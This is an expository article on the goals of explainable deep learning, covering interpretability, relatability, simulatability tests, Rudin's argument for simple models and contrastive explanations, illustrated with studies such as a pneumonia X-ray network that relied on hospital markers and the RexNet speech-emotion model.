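# Interpretability, relatability, context and intermediate reasoning as goals of explainable deep learning

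## The four qualities and where they come from

Explainable deep learning tries to give people reasons for the decisions of deep neural networks. Banks use these networks to evaluate loans, hospitals use them to help diagnose disease, and police forces use them to recover evidence from video. In each case a person is responsible for what happens next, and a score alone gives that person little basis for deciding what to do. Researchers disagree about what explanation should accompany the score. One survey of the field lists four qualities that a good explanation would have, and many of the disagreements are about what a particular quality requires.

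### Deep networks and the ways of explaining them

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations. An image enters as a grid of numbers. The first layer of units multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. This repeats until the last layer gives a score for each possible label. A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors.

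All of a network's calculations can be inspected, but there are too many to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned weights and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. They point out that printing every weight and operation would be a complete explanation of a network. No one could follow the printout. The weights also have no names, because the network forms its own features during training, and a feature may not match anything a doctor has a word for. Any explanation that a person can read therefore leaves out most of the calculation, and the debate is about which parts to keep.

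Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey with the subtitle *A Field Guide for the Uninitiated* (the Field Guide, for short), sort the methods into three families:

- **Visualisation** marks the parts of the input that most affect the output. The usual product is a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the image, and one way to make it is to cover one patch after another and record how far the score moves.
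- **Distillation** trains a second, simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's outputs, and people then read the simple model in place of the network. Ras and colleagues grant that this yields only a hypothesis about why the network chose a label, since the imitation gives no view of the network's internal representation of the data.
- **Intrinsic methods** build the explanation into the network from the start. Designers may train it to write a sentence of justification along with its label, or to classify an image by its resemblance to stored typical cases that a person can look at.

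### The sentence in the Field Guide

The Field Guide first appeared as a preprint in April 2020, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, and then in a journal in January 2022. Both versions open with the same worry, that a person who is accountable for a decision cannot justify following a network without some account of how it got there. Both then describe an imaginary medical system that predicts whether a patient has a terminal illness. Such a system should offer a rationale, meaning the reasons for its prediction, and physicians and patients alike should be able to understand and trust it. Trust in a decision, the authors write, rests on a rationale with these four qualities:

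1. It is "easily interpretable".
2. It is "relatable to the user".
3. It ties the decision to "contextual information about the choice", or else to things the user has experienced before.
4. It "reflects the intermediate thinking of the user in reaching a decision".

The Field Guide neither defines nor measures the four qualities, and it cites no study for the claim that trust depends on these and not on others. It attributes the field's great variety of definitions and techniques to the "qualitative nature" of the four, and adds that the form of a rationale often follows a researcher's personal idea of what an explanation is. Because it treats defining explanation as a philosophical question outside its aims, it uses a very broad description, which covers any information that helps a user understand and communicate why a model decides as it does. Its discussion of how to evaluate explanations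 uses other terms, chiefly fidelity, consistency, stability and comprehensibility.

The wording can be read in several ways. "Relatable to the user" assumes one user, but the terminal-illness example has two, and a remark about the texture of a shadow on a scan may mean a great deal to the physician and nothing to the patient. The third quality joins two requirements with "or". A system could meet the first by mentioning the patient's age and fever, and the second by showing the doctor a similar case that she treated last year. These features would need different software, and testing one would reveal little about the other. Unsurprisingly, researchers who wanted to build or measure these qualities took different approaches.

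### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Derek Doran, the Field Guide's fourth author, had worked on the same problem three years before the preprint. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched the proceedings of several research conferences from 2007 to 2016 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found that researchers sometimes used these words for a system's inner mechanism and sometimes for how a particular input led to a particular output. To clear this up, they distinguished three kinds of system.

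In an opaque system, the user can't tell how inputs become outputs, either because the owner keeps the workings private or because looking at them doesn't help. In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand the mathematics that maps inputs to outputs, as a statistician can compare the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its answer, and the user draws on her own knowledge to work out how they relate to the answer. Interpretability and comprehensibility are independent, since a system can output helpful symbols while its workings remain opaque. The authors thought deep networks were unlikely to be interpretable to most users.

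Doran and colleagues use a doctor as an illustration. With a patient, she names a few high-level indicators from the tests and gives the diagnosis, much as a comprehensible system would. With other doctors, she can outline the technical reasoning from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis, and they can check each step, as an analyst checks an interpretable model. Doran and colleagues also suggest that a system may sometimes do well to leave things out. A doctor works with a patient's incomplete and partly mistaken preconceptions, and she may spare him worrying details that have no bearing on his treatment. This is sensible with patients, but it is an early sign of trouble for the four qualities, because an explanation tailored this closely to its listener is no longer a full account of how the doctor reached her conclusion.

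The word "interpretable" changed its meaning between the two papers. In 2017 it stood for mathematics that the user can follow. The Field Guide's "easily interpretable" cannot mean that, or no patient could ever receive such a rationale, and in the older vocabulary it is closer to "comprehensible". (Doran and his co-authors considered both kinds of system inadequate, since both leave the user to put the explanation together, and proposed adding a reasoning engine to do that work.)

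The 2017 paper also lists "external traits" that people want from explainable systems: confidence, trust, safety, ethicality and fairness. The traits are external because they depend on the user as well as the machine. For example, two people with different experience of such systems may trust the same one to different degrees. In the first preprint of the Field Guide, Ras and colleagues gave a section to four such traits, confidence, trust, safety and ethics. The journal version drops that section but keeps the sentence with the four qualities.

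A reader who moves between the versions can easily confuse the two lists, because each has four items and both involve trust. The qualities describe a rationale, while the external traits describe what a system should inspire in people or respect in its conduct. Trust is one of the external traits, but it is the intended result of all four qualities together.

In the dropped section, Ras and colleagues held that confidence grows when the rationale for a network's decision matches the user's own thought process. So the Field Guide's request, under the fourth quality, for the intermediate thinking "of the user" is probably worded deliberately. Yet many researchers who want to see intermediate steps want the network's steps, and would consider the user's irrelevant.

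### An X-ray, and whose thinking to show

For example, a network might take a chest X-ray and output "pneumonia" with a score of 0.82. A radiologist looking at the same image expects heart failure. The network's score depends heavily on a marker in the corner of the image that differs between hospitals. An explanation based on the radiologist's reasoning would discuss the size of the heart and the fluid in the lungs, but an explanation of how the network produced its score would have to mention the marker.

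The marker has a basis in fact. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both places reached 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. Ranking the images from the first two by hospital alone, without looking at their content, gave an AUC of 0.861.

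To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well on patients from Indiana (0.732) as on patients from the two hospitals (0.739). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its result for the two hospitals rose to 0.899, and its Indiana result was 0.641. This is strong evidence that a pneumonia network can improve its results by using cues to the hospital instead of signs of disease.

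There is less evidence about the marker itself. It comes from a separate network that the authors trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps for that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the picture. The authors inferred that a network for pneumonia would use the token too. It would not need the token, though, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The invented case is therefore simpler than a real one, because it has one visible object for a saliency map to find, whereas a real network might pick up traces of the hospital almost anywhere in the picture.

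*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing systems, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. In the X-ray case, a fluent sentence about a cloudy patch in the lower left lung would be plausible but unfaithful, while a note that the score depends on the corner marker would be faithful. The radiologist would rightly reject the marker as a reason to diagnose pneumonia, but the model's reliance on it is what she most needs to know about.

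Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to conflate the two. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation he believes is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, that may be the worst case, since he will act on it. They also note that a designer can easily create this problem, because a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the model's decision.

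None of the Field Guide's four qualities, taken literally, requires faithfulness. The word "rationale" may be meant to imply it, and the Field Guide does refer to a satisfactory explanation for the process that led to the recommendation, but the list doesn't include it as a condition. A designer who pursued only these four qualities could build a system whose explanations always mention lungs and never mention markers.

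### Three levels of test

Researchers need a way to test whether an explanation has one of these qualities. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of test instead.

At the most demanding level, experts perform the real task. For the X-ray network, radiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to include explanations written by people as a baseline, which is harder to beat than no explanation. These experiments are slow and expensive, but they test the system in its intended use.

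At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In another version, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. These studies cost less and can include many more people. They suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people grasp under time pressure, better than questions about radiology.

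The cheapest level of evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a model, and shows that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once someone has shown, for instance in experiments with people, that the proxy is a good one. They allow that it may also suit a method that is not yet mature, or a case where experiments on people would be unethical.

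Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people may decide better with an explanation merely because it tends to look more convincing when the model is right. Success at the top level, such as a fall in the radiologists' errors, would therefore show that the explanations helped the radiologists, but not whether they accurately described how the network worked.

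## Explanations a person can follow

The Field Guide's first quality is that a rationale should be "easily interpretable". The most direct reading is that a person can work through the explanation and then use it. A radiologist may have only a minute or two for each image, so an explanation that takes an hour to read is no use to her, however accurate it is. Some researchers who start from this requirement want the model itself to be simple, while others accept a complicated model if they can explain it simply.

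### Ways of understanding a model

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three ways a person might understand how a model works.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. As a practical standard, he suggests that a person given the inputs and the weights should be able to go through every calculation in a reasonable time. A rule with three conditions meets this standard, but a deep image classifier does not.

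A person might instead understand each part of a model. In a decomposable model, every input, weight and calculation has a meaning someone can put into words. For example, one branch of a decision tree might hold all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns that these meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and other signs of vulnerability.

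A person might also understand the training procedure, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee this for deep networks. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who has to retrain a model on new data, but it does little to help a radiologist read a single X-ray.

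A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges the three as levels, so that any simulatable model also has understandable parts and an understandable algorithm. Lipton's definitions don't require this. If a short formula had inputs with names like "variable 17", someone could work it out by hand without knowing what it was about.

Lipton also denies that any type of model is simple by nature. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a small neural network, even though people often say that trees are interpretable and neural networks aren't. The size of a tree can mean its total number of end points or the length of a single path. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have over a million end points, but any one patient passes through only 20 questions. A doctor could check her patient's path in a few minutes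 but could never read the whole tree. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency. A doctor can explain her diagnosis without knowing how her brain arrived at it, so simulatability is a stricter requirement than hospitals place on their staff.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand from the start. She objects to the common practice of keeping a black box and fitting a second model to explain it. The second model must be wrong in some cases, she says, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree on 90% of cases, a judge can't tell whether a particular defendant's case is in the other 10%.

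Even if a second model closely matches the outputs of the model it is meant to explain, it can give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a model might use age and criminal history to predict who will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant given that explanation would read that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, although it never used his race.

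People usually defend black boxes on grounds of accuracy. Rudin answers with a model that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, these three rules are about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She adds that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. (With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is about 73%.)

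This comparison is limited evidence against deep learning. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules therefore match a model that is secret but not necessarily complicated. Her work on electrical failures in New York City is better evidence. Different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while her team made significant improvements by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

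Both cases involve tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests, and Rudin restricts her strongest claim to data of this kind. The variables in an X-ray are the brightnesses of single pixels, and three rules about pixels can't be expected to detect pneumonia. For images and other harder domains, she suggests other kinds of built-in interpretability, such as networks that compare a new case with stored ones, and she believes designers can add some of these without losing accuracy. She grants that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but considers this preferable to a flawed decision about someone's liberty or health.

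### Counting the pieces

To build a simple model, a designer has to tell the training program what simplicity is. The usual approach is to count something: features, rules, or the steps from input to output. Rudin gives a formula for this. The program looks for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × size

where the error rate is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, the size is the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. Take λ = 0.01 and two invented models. One has three rules and is wrong on 33% of cases, so its total is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The other has ten rules and is wrong on 30%, for a total of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The program prefers the three rules, and would switch only if the longer list brought its errors below 26%. Finding the best model is a hard computational problem, because the number of possible rule lists is enormous, but Rudin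 reports that CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Size is still a standard proxy for how easily a person can follow a model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, adopts Lipton's definition of simulatability and applies it by limiting the depth of decision trees and including a method that searches for provably minimal trees. Size is easy to measure, and two laboratories will get the same count. But counting gives every rule the same weight, and readers may find some rules harder than others.

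Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much harder different kinds of complexity make an explanation to follow. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, like those a program might learn, about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. They used aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants either worked out the system's recommendation from the rules, checked a recommendation against them, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the result. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the study's other criteria.

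New concepts slowed people down the most. When the rules relied on more newly defined combinations of conditions, response times rose by as much as 20 seconds, or about six seconds per concept. Longer explanations added around ten seconds, or roughly one second per line. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference. So a designer who counts only lines will underestimate the burden of an explanation shortened by defining many new terms.

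People were also about 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when they spelled out the conditions in each line. The researchers had expected the opposite. However, participants had only just seen these terms, whereas a physician reading the word "pneumonia" already knows what it means.

None of these variations reliably affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so the extra difficulty probably made them slower instead. The results are therefore better evidence of how long careful readers need than of how many mistakes hurried readers would make.

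In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested model size and transparency together in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants worked with a linear model that estimated apartment prices in New York City. Some saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Half saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the rest saw the model as a black box. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed.

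After ten practice apartments, participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights made the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight weights made larger errors than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. Both results recurred in a second experiment with prices scaled down by a factor of ten. In a pilot for a later experiment, people shown the two-feature model and its weights gave first estimates close to the model's price before they had seen it. The authors suspect that these people had absorbed the weights from earlier examples.

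The eight-feature model was decomposable in Lipton's sense, since each weight was a price per unit of something familiar, but people still found it harder to simulate than a black box. The researchers attributed this to information overload, although they had not planned in advance to compare the eight-weight group with the others. Easier simulation also didn't lead to better decisions. People with the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did when doing so would have helped them.

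### Predicting what the network will do

Researchers can turn Lipton's idea of simulatability into a test of whether a person can predict a model's output after seeing its explanations. This test can be used with saliency maps and paragraphs of text, to which a count of features doesn't directly apply. It also suits deep networks, because the person doesn't need to follow every calculation.

Suppose people try to predict whether a network will label each of 50 new X-rays as pneumonia. They predict 31 outputs correctly (62%) without explanations and 38 (76%) after studying explanations. The gain of 14 percentage points measures how much the explanations helped, since people can often predict a good part of a network's behaviour without any. But 50 predictions per round are too few to be confident in this gain. If every prediction were independent, the 95% interval around it would run from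 about −4 to +32 points.

An explanation can spoil this test by revealing the network's output. A note with the words "the network chose pneumonia" would raise the score to 50 out of 50 without teaching the reader anything about the network. Real explanations can reveal the output almost as plainly. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one case, and its standard display includes a predicted score. Experimenters therefore have to separate what people learn from what they can copy. In forward simulation, people study explanations of some cases and then predict the output for different ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the case.

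Someone who knows the correct answer can also predict the network's output without using the explanation. If the network is right about 90% of X-rays, a good radiologist can predict its output most of the time by diagnosing the patients herself.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to prevent both problems. They used two networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of the test cases were ones the network got wrong, so knowing the correct answers didn't help. In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, went back to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests. The table gives their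 results for the income records, with both kinds of simulation combined. Students' average accuracy before seeing explanations was 71%.

| Method | What the student saw | Change in accuracy (points) | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with their estimated weights | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that leads to the opposite output | +5.3 | 4.6 |
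| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar stored case and the features that matter to the match | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Each change has a margin of error of nine or ten points, and only LIME's is clearly above zero. On the film reviews, no method had a clear effect. Prototypes helped by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests when the researchers pooled the two datasets. Even these two successes may not be real, because the researchers made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look like a success by chance. By the second round, the students had also seen the same examples again, which might have helped them without any explanation.

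In one of the failures, the network had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network rated it negative. Anchor's explanation applied only to sentences that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't help students with the altered version.

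For the ratings in the table, students judged whether the explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". If people could recognise a useful explanation, high ratings should go with correct predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of this. On the income records, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. They stress that they haven't ruled out a link, and a modest one would fit their data. Still, students gave the composite explanations the second-highest rating on these records and gained almost nothing from them. There is little reason to think that a survey asking users whether an explanation is clear measures whether they can predict what the model will do.

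More recent studies have kept the test and varied its design:

- In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants learned from explained images and then predicted an image classifier's output from new images alone, alongside a control group that had no explanations.
- The preregistered experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measured how well people predicted an AI's decisions in 20 trials, with its classification hidden, on a task where neither expertise nor visual intuition would help.
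- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, added a third group to one experiment with 242 people. This group received maps of whatever stood out in the picture, whether or not it mattered to the classifier, and predicted the classifier's output less well as a result. A bad explanation may thus be worse than none.

Some recent tests are weaker. For *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), the experimenters chose 20 texts from each of two datasets on which every method was 80 to 90% accurate. A participant could match the model at least 80% of the time just by classifying such texts correctly. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to the competing labels, which nearly reveals the model's output.

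The clearest update on whether explanations help comes from Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Their participants saw a yes-or-no question, a language model's answer and an altered question, and predicted the model's next answer, first without and then with the model's own explanation. An alteration might turn "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. Explanations made people's predictions more accurate, which is a more encouraging result than most of those from 2020. But the size of the benefit depended strongly on how the authors altered the questions, so a gain of 14 points on one set of changes might be 3 on another. (Some researchers now replace the human participants with language models, which, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), can bypass the explanation.)

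Someone can predict a model's output correctly without understanding how the model works. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish functional from structural understanding, using a light switch as an example. Anyone who has used the switch can predict whether the bulb will light, but few could describe the circuit. Rudin's imaginary rule about race would likewise help people predict the arrest model's output while giving them a false idea of how it works. Simulatability is good evidence that someone can predict a model's output on cases like those in the test. It is weaker evidence that they know what the model is doing, and they might predict wrongly on an unusual case.

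### What a short explanation leaves out

A short explanation leaves things out, possibly the things that matter. Rudin makes this complaint about saliency maps, which show which parts of an image influenced a network's output but not how the network used them. She shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look nearly the same. Lage and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which Kulesza and others varied how much of the truth an explanation contained, and found that fuller explanations were important for helping people form an accurate picture of the system.

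A complete explanation also fails if no one can use it, as with the printout of every weight and operation that Gilpin and colleagues imagined. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, make the same point about an explanation with thousands of steps. They aim instead for a "minimally complete explanation", which contains everything needed to explain a decision and nothing else. On this view, the designer should remove only what is redundant.

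Their method applies to networks built from a common type of unit, the ReLU, which outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise passes the sum on. For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the whole network behaves like a single linear model, which is far easier to analyse. The program therefore proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the input through the network and records which units are on.
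2. It writes one condition on the input for each unit, which holds as long as that unit stays on or off.
3. It adds the conditions under which the chosen output beats every alternative.
4. It tests each condition against the others and deletes any that they already guarantee. If one condition is that a speed is below 50 and another that it is below 80, the second can go.

The remaining conditions give an exact explanation, unlike the simplified copies that Rudin criticises, because they come from the network's own calculations. The explanation can still be long, since deleting redundant conditions doesn't limit how many are left. Some of those conditions may also have no bearing on the decision, because an input can cross into a neighbouring region, with a different pattern of units, and still receive the same output. According to the paper, researchers need to check explanations of this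 kind with real users.

An X-ray would be a hard case for the method. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, each condition could be a weighted sum of 50,176 brightness values. Even if only three conditions remained, a radiologist could not understand them, because she has no words for what they describe.

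## Explanations in terms the user already knows

A radiologist thinks about X-rays in terms such as heart size and fluid in the lungs, so even a short explanation is no use to her if it refers only to pixels. If she expected heart failure and the network's output was pneumonia, she also wants to know why it was pneumonia rather than heart failure. Some researchers therefore hold that an explanation should use concepts its readers already have and address their question. This is one reading of the Field Guide's second quality, that a rationale should be "relatable to the user".

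### The question behind "why?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 social science publications about explanation. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of another. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the expected alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who defined simulatability).

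The foil determines what the answer can leave out. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and the user asks why it isn't a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the differences in eyes and wings because the number of legs is enough to tell the two apart. When the user later asks why the picture isn't an octopus, which also has eight legs, the program can only reply that it doesn't classify octopuses.

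The radiologist asks, "Why not heart failure?" Pneumonia and heart failure can both make the lungs look cloudy, so mentioning cloudiness doesn't answer her. A colleague might say that the heart is a normal size and the cloudiness covers only one lobe. If the invented network scores both diseases, the accurate answer is that the corner marker raised the score for pneumonia more than the score for heart failure. If it has no score for heart failure, the accurate answer is like the one about the octopus.

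According to Miller, contrastive questions are also easier to answer, since the explainer needs to know only what separates the fact from the foil. The foil shows which part of the model the person doesn't understand, but people often leave it unstated. A program can't solve this by interpreting "why pneumonia?" as "why pneumonia rather than anything else?", because a proper answer would have to include every cause.

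Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil. People typically ask these "plain fact" questions out of curiosity, and answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes. An engineer checking the network before a hospital buys it might well ask one. The case for contrastive explanations is strongest when an output has surprised someone, as it has the radiologist.

### Guessing the foil

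Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out an unstated foil. The 200 participants read 15 short stories, each leading to an event such as Sally opening a window. One group saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner had in mind from three options, such as that the questioner might have expected Sally to turn on the air conditioning. Other groups judged which option could happen next, which was most similar to the actual event, or which could have happened instead.

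The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by judgments of similarity (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58). This counts against the common software shortcut of using the label closest to the network's own answer as the foil, since that label may be a disease the radiologist never considered.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's top foil matched the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Two smaller models matched it in five and six, about as often as guessing would. So a chatbot explaining a diagnosis may sometimes compare it with a different alternative from the one the doctor has in mind.

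A designer can also predict the foil from the mistakes people tend to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommends exercises. One part chooses a recommendation and another predicts what an average person would choose. The system then finds where the two choices differ, and a language model writes them up as an explanation.

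An experiment with 628 people compared five conditions. Some participants had no AI, and some read a one-sided explanation that only justified the AI's recommendation. The others read an explanation that compared the recommendation with the predicted human choice, a random choice, or an answer they had already given. Comparisons with the predicted choice improved people's skill at the task significantly more than one-sided explanations did, and their decisions were no less accurate. The predicted choice worked only marginally better than a random one, so it is less certain that the comparison has to use the choice the person would have made. Asking people for their answer first brought no clear gain in learning, and those participants felt less competent and less autonomous. The study measured only short-term learning.

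### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same input, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows how the output would change if the input were different. For the X-ray, a counterfactual explanation might be that the pneumonia score would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.45 without the corner marker. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes. If a bank refuses a loan, "why refused rather than approved?" and "what change would have led to approval?" can have almost the same answer.

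When there are more outcomes, researchers disagree about which kind of explanation people want. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) argue that someone who asks why an expected outcome didn't occur wants to know which differences in the input would have produced it. This is plausible for a loan applicant, who may be able to raise his income. The radiologist can't change her patient's heart, but an altered X-ray could still show her what the network would have scored as heart failure.

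Counterfactuals for images can also fail to inform people because the smallest change that alters the output may be invisible. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made imperceptible changes to a picture of something other than a zebra, and the network then labelled it a zebra with 99% confidence. As a counterfactual, the altered picture would be accurate about the network, but a person would see no difference between it and the original. A designer who wants people to learn from counterfactuals has to restrict them to changes people can notice and, preferably, describe.

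### Relating one voice to another

Zhang and Lim are unusual in making relatability their stated goal. They argue that existing explanations are too technical and lack meaning for users, and propose that an explanation should relate a prediction to other concepts, example cases and cues. They apply this to a network that recognises emotions in speech. To explain why a voice is angry rather than happy, the system could play the same sentence in a happy voice and point out that the angry one is louder and slower. They chose sound partly because most people cannot read the usual explanation, a saliency map drawn over a chart of frequencies.

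Their model, RexNet, imitates a psychological account of perception, in which people select part of what they sense, organise it into cues and interpret the cues as a concept. It works as follows:

1. A network makes a first guess at the emotion, and the program marks the moments in the recording that favour this emotion over a rival.
2. A generator produces a new version of the recording in the rival emotion, while trying to keep the words and the speaker the same.
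3. The program measures six cues in both versions: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses. It describes the original as higher, lower or similar on each.
4. The last part of the network combines the differences in cues with the first guess and outputs the final emotion.

Step 1 uses a simple formula:

contrastive importance = importance for the predicted emotion × (1 − importance for the rival)

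Suppose one moment scores 0.9 for "angry" and 0.8 for "happy". Its contrastive importance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. Another moment scores 0.6 for "angry" and 0.1 for "happy", so its contrastive importance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. The second moment is highlighted more strongly because it better distinguishes "angry" from "happy".

Zhang and Lim trained RexNet on recordings of 24 actors who read fixed sentences in eight emotions. Its final answer was right for 78.5% of the test recordings, compared with 75.7% for an ordinary network, so the extra parts didn't reduce accuracy. The generator was much weaker, as a classifier identified the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated recordings, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Zhang and Lim therefore replaced the generated voices in the user studies with real recordings of the same actor saying the same words in another emotion.

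In the first study, 14 people thought aloud as they listened. Many found the comparison recordings intuitive, but some struggled with the cues, and one called them "too abstract" compared with the clips. Several listened for a rising or falling tone, which RexNet doesn't measure. Another participant disagreed that a happy and a surprised voice had similar speaking rates. A familiar term like "speaking rate" doesn't help someone who hears the voices differently.

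For the controlled study, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people and excluded 14 who never played a recording. They assigned participants to five conditions, one without explanations. Participants listened to a recording, saw or heard any explanations their condition provided, and divided their confidence among the possible emotions without being shown RexNet's answer. The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation. Because the researchers made many comparisons, they required a p-value below .005. A smaller p-value means that the difference would be less likely to arise by chance.

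| Explanation | Confidence in the correct emotion | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Marked moments | No significant gain | Marginally higher |
| Comparison recordings | Marginal gain (p = .016) | Higher |
| Comparison recordings and cues | Significant gain (p = .0007) | Higher |
| All three | No significant gain | Higher |

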